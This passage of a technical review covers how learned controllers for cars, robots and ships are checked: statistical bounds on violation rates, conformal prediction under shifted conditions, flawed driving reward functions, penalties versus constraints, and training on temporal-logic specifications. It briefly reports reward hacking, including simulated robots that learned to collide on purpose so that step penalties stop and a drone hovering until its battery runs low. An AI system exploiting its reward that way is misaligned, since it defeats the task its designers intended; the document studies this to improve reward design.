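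Part-X's estimate for the rule about second gear is harder to excuse. With the input format that allows sudden changes, Part-X again gave an upper limit of zero for the share of inputs that violate the rule, although it had found violations in all ten of its own searches. Random sampling found a violation after about 74 simulations on average, which suggests a share of more than 1 per cent. Khandait and colleagues do not explain these figures. One likely cause is that gear changes make the robustness value jump, which a smooth model handles badly.

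### How many clean runs bound the violation rate

Random runs are poor at finding rare violations, but they can show how often violations occur. A directed search can't show this because it deliberately picks unusual inputs. On AT1, gpt-5-mini produced a violation in every simulation it ran, but this doesn't mean that the car always breaks the limit.

Suppose each run violates the rule with an unknown probability p, and n independent runs are all clean. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

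p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. A hundred clean runs give an upper bound of about 3 per cent, and a thousand give 0.3 per cent. The second bound applies to the Car2D controller of Kresse and colleagues, whose proof failed despite 1,000 clean runs. Showing that violations occur in fewer than one run in a million takes about 3 million clean runs. At 7 seconds a run, the racing car that Ivanov and colleagues built would need about 243 days of driving. A group of computers can simulate that much driving, but it is hardly practical for a single car in a corridor. If one of the runs violates the rule, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

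The bound holds for a controller that the developers chose before the test. Training tends to produce many versions, and picking the one with the best test record invalidates the bound. Suppose 50 versions each violate the rule in 4 per cent of runs, and the developers test each version 100 times. Any one version has only a 1.7 per cent chance of showing no violations, but the chance that at least one of the 50 shows none is about 57 per cent. The formula would then put that version's violation rate below 3 per cent, when the true rate is 4 per cent. Testing the chosen version on a fresh set of runs avoids the problem.

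### A bound on the next trace

The zero-failure bound uses only the verdicts. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys conformal prediction, a statistical method that also uses the robustness values. The method requires the traces to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability distribution. Independent runs under the same conditions meet this requirement.

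Suppose the lowest robustness value among 99 runs is 0.4. Then the next run has a value of at least 0.4 with probability at least 99 per cent. The order of the runs makes no difference, so each of the 100 runs is equally likely to have the lowest value, and the new one falls below all the others with probability at most 1 in 100. This argument does not depend on how the controller works or on the shape of the distribution. Since 0.4 is positive, the next run also satisfies the rule with probability at least 99 per cent.

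More runs allow a less extreme bound at the same level. With 999 runs, the bound can be the tenth-lowest value instead of the lowest, so a single outlier affects it less. With only 50 runs, the method gives no 99 per cent bound.

The 99 per cent is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that one might have drawn. In about 37 per cent of such sets, the chance that a new run stays above the set's lowest value is below 99 per cent, and in about 5 per cent it is below 97 per cent. This agrees with the zero-failure bound, which for 99 runs without a violation gives a violation rate of at most 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

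### When conditions change

Both results hold only for the distribution that produced the runs. None of the 15,000 random simulations of AT1 produced a violation, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the violation rate is 0.02 per cent. That bound is valid for a driver who picks throttle and brake values at random, but a driver who holds the accelerator all the way down breaks the limit every time.

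Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a much smaller change on a simulated F-16 that must stay at least 60 feet up, in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*. A neural network predicts the last five steps of a flight. Conformal prediction then subtracts a safety margin from the predicted robustness value, so that the true value should exceed the result in at least 80 per cent of flights. They set the margin using 2,000 flights with random noise that had a standard deviation of 3, then tested it on flights where the standard deviation was 3.5. In 50 repetitions, the ordinary margin was large enough in fewer than 80 per cent of flights.

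A wider margin restored the promised level. The ordinary method sorts the 2,000 prediction errors and uses the 1,601st smallest as its margin, while the corrected method uses roughly the 1,885th. Calculating the correction requires an upper bound on the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. Here the bound was 0.142. Zhao and colleagues built the example themselves and could estimate the distance, but they note that it is often unknown in practice.

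*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that if the margin is left unchanged and the distance between the old and new conditions is at most ρ (here not the robustness value), the guarantee falls by at most ρ. A 99 per cent guarantee could drop to 84.8 per cent in conditions as different as those for the F-16. Widening the margin can't restore it to 99 per cent, however many runs one collects under the old conditions, because up to 14.2 per cent of the new flights could behave in ways the old ones never did. The distance between random pedal use and a driver who always floors the pedal is 1, the largest possible, so no guarantee remains.

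Other methods use data from the new conditions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, write that real settings frequently violate the exchangeability assumption. They estimate how much more likely each trace is under the new conditions than under the old ones and weight it accordingly. The guarantee depends on how good those estimates are, and reweighting can't account for kinds of traces that never occurred in the old data.

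A controller can also use these bounds while it runs. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a monitor that computes the lowest robustness value within the widened bounds and triggers a safety override if that value is negative. This method, too, assumes that the change in conditions stays within a stated limit.

### Counterexamples, rates and proofs

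A check can produce a counterexample, which shows that the controller can violate its specification, a violation rate with a confidence level, which estimates how often it does, or a proof that it satisfies the specification.

| Result | What it needs | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | a simulator and a successful search | at least one permitted run breaks the rule | how likely such a run is |
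| Rate with a confidence level | many independent runs from a stated distribution | violations are rarer than a stated limit | rare violations, and all other conditions |
| Proof | equations for the plant and the controller | no run in the stated collection breaks the rule | runs outside the collection |

If a counterexample exists, the specification cannot be proved for any set of runs that includes it, but violations may still be very rare, as AT1 shows. A proof implies that the violation rate is zero for the runs it covers. A low violation rate does not imply that either a counterexample or a proof exists.

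The most useful result depends on the decision. An engineer who wants to fix a fault gains most from a counterexample, which can also serve as training data. An insurer needs a violation rate for the roads and drivers it will cover. If a single violation could kill someone and the conditions are hard to predict, a low rate in simulation is weak support for using the controller.

Counterexamples are easy to check, but the check can still go wrong. Khandait and colleagues rerun the inputs that competitors submit. They could not confirm some of FalCAuN's violations because the tool checks the signals only at separate moments, not in between. The rules also required a throttle angle below 61.2 degrees. ARIsTEO's inputs were just under that limit, but the results file rounded them to exactly 61.2, so the checker rejected them as invalid.

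## How reward functions depart from requirements

Because rewards add up, a controller can offset a finite penalty for a violation with rewards it gains elsewhere. A requirement such as "never touch the wall" does not allow this trade-off.

### The price of a violation

Suppose a car can overtake on a bend. Overtaking gains g in reward, a collision costs c, and the chance of a collision is p. Overtaking then changes the expected return by g − pc, which is positive whenever

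p < g/c

With a reward of g = 0.5 for each overtake and a penalty of c = 100 for a collision, the reward-maximising policy overtakes whenever the chance of a collision is below 0.5 per cent. If the chance is 0.4 per cent, each overtake gains 0.1 on average. Over 200 overtakes, the average gain is 20, and the chance of at least one collision is about 55 per cent. If a collision also ends the run, the car loses its later rewards too, which in effect raises c.

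Raising the penalty c to 1,000 lowers the threshold to 0.05 per cent, and raising it to 10,000 lowers it to 0.005 per cent, but the threshold never reaches zero. A high penalty can also make driving not worthwhile at all. Suppose a trip is worth 10 and even the most careful driver collides on 0.2 per cent of trips. If a parked car receives no reward, driving is worthwhile only while c is below 10/0.002, or 5,000, so with a penalty of 10,000 the best policy is to stay parked.

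For a controller that is still learning, parking becomes the better option at a much lower collision penalty c. If the controller collides on one trip in five, driving beats parking only while c is below 50. A penalty of 100 can therefore be too low to stop a skilled controller from overtaking on bends, but high enough to teach one that is still learning to stay parked, so that it never gets the practice it needs.

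Safety terms in a reward function can cause problems when their weights are too high or too low. *Imagined Potential Games* (2024), which trains simulated robots to pass each other in narrow spaces, reports that a high collision penalty made the robots keep too far from obstacles. With a low penalty, they sometimes learned to collide, because a collision ended the run and prevented further penalties. In *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025), raising the weight on safety from 0.8 to 1.2 made a skidding car avoid obstacles less often, probably because the controller became too cautious to complete the manoeuvre.

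The driving simulator in *SceneFactory* (2026) subtracts 6 for a collision and 0.05 for each step at less than 1 metre per second, to discourage cars from learning to stop and wait. Ignoring discounting and the other terms, a car loses as much reward by waiting for 120 steps as by colliding. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 for reaching the goal, subtracts 0.75 for a collision and lets the car drive on afterwards, so a car that collides once on the way to its goal still earns a net reward of 0.25.

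### What published driving rewards accept

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on driving controllers trained by reinforcement learning. They examined ten closely, asking the researchers for details that the publications left out, and developed eight sanity checks for reward functions.

One way to check a reward function is to see whether it ranks two trips as people would. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash the higher return. The table shows four of the nine.

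| Task | Parked | Crash halfway | Completed trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving in the CARLA simulator | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 |
| Left turn at an intersection | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Driving among pedestrians | −120 | −2,342 | −31.4 |

The CARLA reward gives 1 point per metre and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage, so one extra metre offsets the damage from 50,000 such collisions. A crash halfway through the trip also ends the run, which loses the car about 500 points for the remaining distance. Finishing the trip therefore earns more than crashing, but a car that is sure to crash halfway still earns more than one that stays parked.

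The last two rewards in the table rank the trips correctly, so Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. At the intersection, a completed turn scores 1.8 more than waiting and a crash scores 9.1 less. Turning and waiting therefore have the same average score when the car crashes on 1.8/(1.8 + 9.1) of its attempts, or about one in six. The turn is about 20 metres long, so this is one collision every 0.11 kilometres.

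The reward for driving among pedestrians has a much larger collision penalty, over 2,300 at the car's usual speed, but the effect of any such penalty depends on how the reward scores the alternatives. (Knox and colleagues print −515.71 as the return for this crash, but their formula gives −2,342, the value that leads to their published result.) The car loses 1 point per second while it waits. If the wait ends after 120 seconds, driving and waiting score equally on average when the car crashes on 3.8 per cent of its 40-metre trips, or once every 1.02 kilometres. If the wait lasts 240 seconds, they score equally at one crash every 0.42 kilometres.

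Knox and colleagues compared these figures with human drivers. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving scores higher than parking for a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as they estimate drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 do. That estimate is rough and counts only crashes that the police recorded, while a simulated collision may be a light touch. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game. But these details are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000. A more serious limitation is that the calculations ignore discounting, which nearly all of the publications used in training. The calculations therefore describe the stated task better than the objective that the algorithm maximised.

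Another check concerns reward shaping, which adds rewards for behaviour that usually helps, such as staying near the centre of the lane. Thirteen of the 19 publications used it. Shaping can speed up learning, but it can also change which policy is best. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The practice remains common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists about thirty papers that reward a car for keeping its heading in line with the road.

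Knox and colleagues also warn against tuning a reward by trial and error until the trained controller looks good. All eight research teams that described their design process had tuned their rewards this way. The resulting reward may suit only the algorithm, training time and roads used in the tuning, and nobody has checked what behavior it encourages elsewhere.

One objection to these checks is that a realistic collision penalty would stop an inexperienced controller from driving at all. Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start with a controller that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The final reward still reflects the risk people would accept.

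### Attempts to automate the checks

In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) looked for a comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards and found only the manual checks of Knox and colleagues. They consider some of these checks impractical to do by hand for a task as complex as driving. They call for an automatic framework and suggest starting with software that generates dangerous traffic situations. They also found that most rewards add up their terms, which leaves no way to give safety priority over progress.

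*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) later automated part of this work with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a reward with a person's rankings of pairs of trips. If there are no ties, the coefficient is the number of pairs on which the two agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total. It ranges from −1 to 1 and can be computed without training a controller. In a study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners picked rewards that trained good controllers 41 per cent more often when they had access to the coefficient. The test task was a small game, much simpler than driving.

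An example from the paper shows how much the coefficient depends on which trips the person ranks. A reward gives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, which is a sensible order. But a car that succeeds on 90 per cent of trips and crashes on the rest averages 4, so it ranks above the parked car. If a person disagrees about that pair and agrees about the other five, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. That looks fairly good, although the reward's one mistake is about how much risk to accept. If the person never ranks the risky car, the coefficient is 1.

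*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) generates many candidate rewards for a racing game and uses the trajectory alignment coefficient to discard doubtful ones before training. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses the coefficient to help people tune rewards by hand and, in a modified form, to train a reward model directly from human preferences. These methods make it easier to find a bad reward, but someone still has to choose comparisons that reveal the problem. None of them searches for situations where a reward conflicts with a written requirement.

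### Reward hacking and the three sources of the gap

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting a loophole in the reward function instead of solving the intended task. It also gives a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues (2022), under which a reward is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward, which captures what people want. In one of the textbook's examples, a drone rewarded for providing network coverage hovers near users until its battery is dangerously low. Knox and colleagues object to the term "reward hacking" because it implies the controller is at fault for correctly maximising a flawed reward.

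A typical loophole is a reward for every metre of progress towards a goal with no penalty for moving away. A car can then drive in circles and collect the reward on each lap. Potential-based shaping closes this loophole by assigning every state a value Φ and adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. The intermediate terms cancel over a whole run, so circling gains nothing and the best policy stays the same.

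A controller can break a requirement because the reward omits it or gives it too little weight. Even if the reward is correct, the controller can break a requirement because training fails to find the best policy.

A reward can omit part of a requirement in subtle ways. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a planner using a score that compares its proposed path with paths rated by people, but only at 3 and 5 seconds, so deviations at other times don't lower the score. To close this gap, the paper also scores the path at 1, 2 and 4 seconds during training. Some requirements are hard to include at all. Manganaris and colleagues note that ordinary rewards can't concisely express tasks that extend over time, which is one reason to build rewards from STL formulas.

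Omitting a requirement from the reward may also affect what a controller attends to. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) compared driving networks trained on the same data with different rewards. In 16 of 26 scenarios, a network whose reward penalised getting close to a collision gave other vehicles on average 151 per cent more attention than a network without that penalty, even when no collision threatened. Attention here means weights inside the network, so the result is only indirect evidence about how safely either network drives.

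Training failures can look like reward failures. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) trained a robot arm to reach a goal without hitting pillars. In early runs, where a collision ended the attempt, the controller without an added safety term ended up colliding every time. The paper treats this as a failure to learn, but the reward also penalised every step, and an early collision stops those penalties, as with the robots that collided on purpose. A clearer case is the cruise-control task of Kresse and colleagues, where repairing the controllers raised their mean reward, so training had failed to find safer behaviour that also scored higher.

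Knox and colleagues suggest a test for loopholes that can help separate the three causes. It compares the return of a run that contains the bad behaviour with the return of the same run, changed as little as possible to remove that behaviour. If the returns are equal, as for the racing car that passes too close to a wall without touching it, the reward probably omits the requirement. If the bad run scores higher, the penalty is too low, and if it scores lower, training is at fault. When outcomes depend on chance, the test must compare averages over many runs, because a reckless overtaking manoeuvre that happens to succeed will usually outscore a cautious lap.

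This comparison requires the returns, which publications often leave out. Of the eight papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only three reported returns. The other five measured success differently, which makes it hard to tell whether frequent collisions came from the reward or the training.

### When a penalty is enough

The trade-off at g/c exists only when outcomes are random. If the same action in the same state always has the same result, a planned manoeuvre either causes a violation or doesn't, so p is 0 or 1. Any c larger than g then makes the violation a bad choice.

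Discounting complicates this, because the violation may come long after the action that made it unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) works out how large the penalty must be. Suppose rewards lie between r_min and r_max, an unsafe action leads to a violation within H steps, and from then on the controller receives −C at every step. An unsafe run can earn at most

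[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ)

A safe run earns at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe run is therefore always better if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

The penalty C must be larger when training discounts the future more heavily. With rewards between 0 and 1 and H = 50, C must exceed 0.65 if the discount factor γ is 0.99, and 193 if γ is 0.9.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, make the strongest case for penalties. They proved that some finite penalty makes every optimal controller both safe and as good as any safe controller can be, and that any larger penalty works too. Their proof requires that:

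- the plant is deterministic;
- the controller starts in a state from which it can avoid failure forever;
- once failure has become unavoidable, it happens within a fixed time;
- the requirement allows no risk at all.

One test of the idea used a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the satellite earned a reward of 1 near the target altitude at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could collect reward while passing through that altitude on its way to failure. When it earned reward only by settling at the target, any penalty above zero was enough. A similar result in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) holds only if the reward contains no extra guidance terms, which supports the warning about reward shaping.

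For plants with random behaviour, a penalty can still limit the probability of a violation. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves a bound that can be illustrated with simple numbers. Suppose the highest possible average reward is 100 without the rule and 80 for policies that never break it. With the penalty added, the optimal policy must score at least 80 on average, since a policy that never breaks the rule incurs no penalties. Its average reward before penalties is at most 100, so its average penalty is at most 20. If every run with a violation incurs a penalty of at least c, the probability of a violation is at most 20/c, or 1 per cent when c is 2,000.

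Sometimes no policy can avoid every violation. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) derived a penalty large enough that the optimal policy minimizes the probability of a violation. The penalty must exceed the range of the rewards times D/K, where D is the longest expected run and K, between 0 and 1, measures how much the controller's choices affect the chance of ending safely. With rewards from −0.1 to 1, runs of up to 20 steps and K = 0.5, the penalty must exceed 44. If K is 0.05, it must exceed 440. They assume that every run ends in either a goal or an unsafe state, so the controller cannot stay still forever. They also found that large penalties slowed learning.

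All of these results concern optimal policies. Massiani and colleagues note that their analysis does not hold for neural network controllers, where changing the action in one state also changes the actions in others. They leave open whether a finite penalty is enough for such controllers.

### Constraints instead of prices

Constrained reinforcement learning specifies the requirement separately from the reward. The algorithm maximises one return while keeping others within stated limits, for example "reach the goal quickly, with at most one collision per 1,000 trips on average". The usual method adds a penalty for each constraint and adjusts the penalty's weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, during training, raising it while the controller exceeds the limit and lowering it while the controller is below the limit.

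Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that fixed penalties are the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. In one of their examples, no fixed penalty gives the right answer. The task is to make cos x as small as possible for x between 0 and 90 degrees, while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30 degrees. A penalty with fixed weight c changes the task to minimising cos x + c·sin x. This curve bulges upwards in the middle, so its lowest point is always at one end. That point is 90 degrees if c is below 1, which breaks the limit, and 0 degrees if c is above 1, which is needlessly cautious. An adjustable weight found the right answer, but only with a suitably damped update rule.

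They also argue that constraints make it easier to hold developers to account. Raising a limit from one collision in 1,000 trips to one in 100 visibly weakens the requirement, while lowering a penalty weight can look like routine tuning.

Even adjusting the reward's weights can fail to produce a policy that meets the requirements. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms and otherwise as much time as possible in the corridor between them. It can stay in a room but has to keep moving in the corridor. If one room has a higher weight, the highest-scoring policy never visits the other. If the weights are equal, policies that neglect one room score as well as policies that visit both. The paper's method keeps adjusting the weights while the robot is running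 and gives them to the controller as inputs, so that the robot heads for whichever room it has neglected.

This guarantees the required shares of time only in the long run, which suits monitoring tasks better than safety requirements. A limit on average collisions still allows a collision on any particular trip. Setting the limit to zero rules this out in theory, but the algorithm has to estimate the average from a finite number of runs. In Nangue Tasse and colleagues' robot navigation tests, two constrained algorithms with a limit of zero still often entered the unsafe regions, while an ordinary algorithm trained with their penalty learned to avoid them. Massiani and colleagues cite another benchmark in which penalties did better than constrained algorithms. Ramirez and colleagues' evidence for constraints comes mostly from image classifiers and similar tasks, where developers can measure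 directly how far the network is from the limit.

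## Training on the specification itself

With penalties and constraints, developers still have to turn the requirement into numbers by hand. An STL formula already has a numerical robustness value, which they could use as the reward.

In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) used a formal specification to train a robot arm to put a slice of bread into a toaster. They wrote the task in a logic similar to STL whose operators don't need time windows. The arm must never hit the table or the toaster, must at some point reach the slot, and must keep its gripper closed until then and open afterwards. The only reward was the formula's robustness value at the end of each six-second attempt. After 80 rounds of ten attempts, the arm succeeded in all ten test trials. When trained on a hand-written reward, a weighted sum with three tuned weights, it never learned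 when to open the gripper. Ten successes in ten trials are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but in this comparison the formula was clearly easier to learn from than the weighted sum.

### Why the current state is not enough

*Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of why a controller trained on robustness values needs to know more than the current state. Suppose a robot is at position 2 and must get past 3 before a deadline. With one step left, it has to head straight there, but with plenty of time it may do better to go somewhere else first. A policy that depends only on position can't be right in both cases.

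Rules with nested windows also depend on the recent past, so Aksaray and colleagues replaced the current state with a list of the latest states. In one test, a robot on a grid of 16 squares had to visit two regions at least once in every two-step window. This required tracking its three latest positions, which can form 676 sequences. The rule that gives a car 60 steps to return to the track would require tracking the latest 61 positions. Even if the car could move to only two positions at each step, there would be about 10¹⁸ sequences from each starting point.

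Later methods store less information. In *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026) turn the formula into a tube, a set of permitted states that moves and changes size over time. Every run that stays inside the tube satisfies the formula, so the controller needs only the current state and the time. The reward at each step measures how far inside or outside the tube the state is.

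In one test by Jagabathula and colleagues, a cart had to swing up a pole and balance it while moving to one region between 10 and 12 seconds and to another between 18 and 20. During the first period, the controller briefly left the tube it was trained to stay inside. They report that it still satisfied the rule, which is possible because the tube covers only one way of doing so, but the tube's guarantee no longer applied to that run. The reward for a box-shaped tube also adds up the margins for the separate state variables, so a large margin in one can offset a violation in another. With equal weights, a cart 0.1 outside its range and a pole 0.2 inside its range still give a reward of 0.1. Jagabathula and colleagues leave hard safety guarantees to future work.

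Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, train on short formulas about recent events and use long formulas to judge complete episodes. They do this because the value of a long formula gives little information about the final verdict until the episode ends. A controller can do well on the short formulas and still fail the long one, so the long formulas serve as a separate check.

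### One moment decides the score

In the speed example, the reading of 102 sets the robustness value at −12. Driving more slowly at any of the other three moments doesn't change the value, so the controller gets no credit for it. Li and colleagues see an advantage in this, because training concentrates on whichever part of the task is currently worst. They also warn that it makes the reward sensitive to units. The gripper's position ran from 0 to 100, a much larger range than the arm's distances, so they had to rescale it to keep one part of the formula from dominating.

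Singh and Saha (2022), in *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning*, tried to remove this effect, known as shadowing. They cite a proof by Várnai and Dimarogonas that no formula for "and" can have all three of these properties:

- it is sound, so a positive result means that every part holds;
- it is idempotent, so combining a value with itself gives the same value;
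- it is smooth, which helps training algorithms that follow gradients.

Singh and Saha gave up soundness. For n parts with robustness values ρ₁ to ρₙ, their "and" is

[ρ₁ + … + ρₙ − δ·erf(0.3δ)] / n

where δ is the gap between the largest and smallest values and erf is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. For the values 10, 10 and −1, δ is 11 and erf is almost exactly 1, so the result is (19 − 11)/3, or about 2.7. The score is positive although one part of the rule fails.

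Experiments on simulated robots that walk, hop or swim compared this reward with ordinary robustness. On the five robots with a safety rule, both rewards produced controllers that obeyed it in at least 99 of 100 test runs. The new reward mainly improved progress. With it, a one-legged hopper covered 17 metres instead of 12, and a four-legged robot covered 85 instead of 35. Under another variant of the robustness value, the four-legged robot obeyed its safety rule in all 100 runs but moved only about 0.3 metres.

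Singh and Saha argue that a reward doesn't need to be sound as long as it leads to good behaviour, and they judged safety with the original definition. This is reasonable, but a high training score is then no longer evidence that the controller meets the rule.

### Average robustness and the chance of satisfaction

Even with the original definition, maximising average robustness is different from maximising the chance of satisfying the rule. Suppose policy A has a robustness of +10 in 90 per cent of runs and −1 in the rest, so its mean is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 8.9. Policy B has a robustness of +1 in every run. Training on the mean favours A, which violates the rule in one run out of ten, although B never violates it. Bozkurt and colleagues reject average robustness as an objective for this reason.

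Capping the robustness value can help, but choosing the cap takes as much care as choosing a penalty weight. With a cap of 1, policy A averages 0.8 and training favors policy B. Raising the cap to 1.5 increases A's average to 1.25, and training favors A again.

A mean score close to the maximum limits the violation rate. If no run can score above M and the mean is m, at most a share 1 − m/M of runs can violate the rule, because a violating run scores at most zero. With M = 10, the limit is 11 per cent for policy A, which is close to its true rate, but 90 per cent for policy B, which never violates the rule.

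The direct remedy is to reward a run with 1 if it satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Policy B then scores 1 and policy A 0.9. But this reward can be harder to learn from. Aksaray and colleagues trained one policy for each objective on the grid task, with 2,000 episodes each. The policy trained for robustness satisfied the rule in 93.6 per cent of 500 test runs, compared with 73.2 per cent for the one trained for probability of satisfaction. They attribute the difference to robustness giving a near miss more reward than a run that fails badly, while the other objective rewards both equally.

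This result is weaker evidence for average robustness than it looks. A policy that maximised the chance of satisfaction would do at least as well on that measure as any other, so the second training run did not find such a policy. The learning rate fell by 5 per cent with every episode, so learning had almost stopped after the first 200.

The first policy's objective was not quite average robustness either. To get rewards that they could add up, Aksaray and colleagues replaced the minimum in "always" with a sum of exponentials, so that each step earns

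−exp(−50ρ)

where ρ is the robustness value of the inner rule for the latest window. A single value of −1 then costs about 5 × 10²¹, far more than good behaviour at other times can make up. Under this reward, policy B beats policy A. Their proof that the two objectives nearly agree treats the average of a logarithm as if it were the logarithm of an average, which is not valid in general when runs vary at random. The policy may have done well partly because its reward punished violations much more heavily than average robustness would.

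### Reward machines for STL

A reward machine is an automaton that runs alongside the controller and calculates the reward. Bozkurt and colleagues build one from an STL formula. The machine's state records which parts of the formula the run has satisfied, which are still pending and how long each pending deadline has been running. The controller receives this record along with the state of the plant, so it doesn't need the full history.

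One of their examples is the rule that, from some moment on, whenever a machine leaves the region between positions 3 and 5, it must return within 1 time unit. The learner chooses that moment. After that, each departure starts a timer, which ends in "returned in time" or "too late". The reward machine also checks for further departures while the timer runs.

Positions near the edge of the region count as partly inside and partly outside, so the reward machine spreads a total weight of 1 over its possible states. The reward is 0.1 times the combined weight on the states "on track" and "returned in time". Counting edge positions this way gives the learner a reason to keep a margin. The table shows a short run that starts when the learner commits to the rule.

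| Position | Time since last reading | On track | Timer running | Returned in time | Too late | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 3.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The position 3.1 counts as 60 per cent inside and 40 per cent outside. Half of the 40 per cent starts a timer, and the other half goes back to "on track" to cover later departures. At 5.0, exactly on the edge, half the weight on the first timer moves to "returned in time", and a second timer starts. At the last reading the machine is well inside the region. The second timer has run for only 0.3, so its weight also moves to "returned in time". The first has run for 1.2, over the limit, so its remaining weight of 0.1 is lost.

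If r is the full reward for one step, the method discounts later rewards by 1 − r, so a run with full reward at every step has a total of

r + r(1 − r) + r(1 − r)² + … = 1

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected total reward of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. A total of 1 is possible only if every step earns the full reward, which means no obligation is ever pending or broken.

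The theorem does not cover a policy whose total is slightly lower. Take the rule "always safe" and a discount factor of 0.99, the value used in the paper's experiments. A controller that breaks the rule at about step 460 of every run has collected 0.99 by then. A controller that breaks it at the first step in 1 per cent of runs, and never in the others, also averages 0.99. A score of 0.99 can therefore correspond to a violation rate of 1 per cent or 100 per cent. The score approaches the probability of satisfaction only as r shrinks towards zero.

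For many rules, no policy can reach a total reward of 1, because a controller that must first travel to a goal earns less than the full reward on the way. This is true of every rule in Bozkurt and colleagues' experiments. Each requires a machine to move past +3 and later past −3, and the machine can't be in both places at its first step. The theorem therefore never applies to the controllers they trained.

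The experiments are still the best evidence that training on a formula can work. They used five simulated machines, including a cart with a pole and several robot arms. The simpler rule required each machine to visit the two regions in order and stay between −6 and 6. The full rule also required each machine to return to the middle, between −2 and 2, within 30 steps of visiting either region. (The printed formula for the middle requires a position of at least 2 and at most −2, which is impossible, but the text gives the intended range.) The comparison methods used robustness values as the reward and had either up to 500 past readings or a network with its own memory.

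On the simpler rule, controllers trained with reward machines quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1, while the other methods came close on only one of the robot arms. On the full rule, Bozkurt and colleagues describe the reward-machine controllers' satisfaction rates as optimal or near-optimal. The other methods did much worse than they had on the simpler rule. A version without the partly-inside positions satisfied the rules about as often, but usually with smaller margins.

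Each rate comes from only 100 test episodes, so a controller with no recorded violations could still have a violation rate of 3 per cent. The published curves plot the highest value among neighbouring checkpoints, which can hide brief drops. The reward machine's memory held 50 entries, and Bozkurt and colleagues name this limit as the method's main weakness because a rule with many overlapping deadlines could fill it. Once the memory is full, the method treats any new obligation as broken, which lowers the reward but can't make a violation look like a success.

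### Training on the runs that fail

A good reward doesn't help with situations that never come up in training. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) alternate between searching for situations in which a simulated ship breaks the traffic rules and training its controller on those situations.

1. The program draws 16 random starting situations with two ships.
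2. For each one, a search varies the other ship's steering and speed to make the learning ship break a rule. It tries up to 320 variations and stops early if it finds a violation. The other ship must obey its own rules throughout.
3. The results go into a pool of 1,024 scenarios, replacing the oldest.
4. The learning ship trains on scenarios drawn at random from the pool, and the next round searches for failures of the updated controller.

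The rules come from COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. Müller and colleagues used the three cases in which the learning ship must give way: when the ships' paths cross, when they meet head-on and when it overtakes. If such an encounter lasts 60 seconds, the ship must change course by at least 20 degrees within the next 75 seconds and be off the collision course within 150 seconds.

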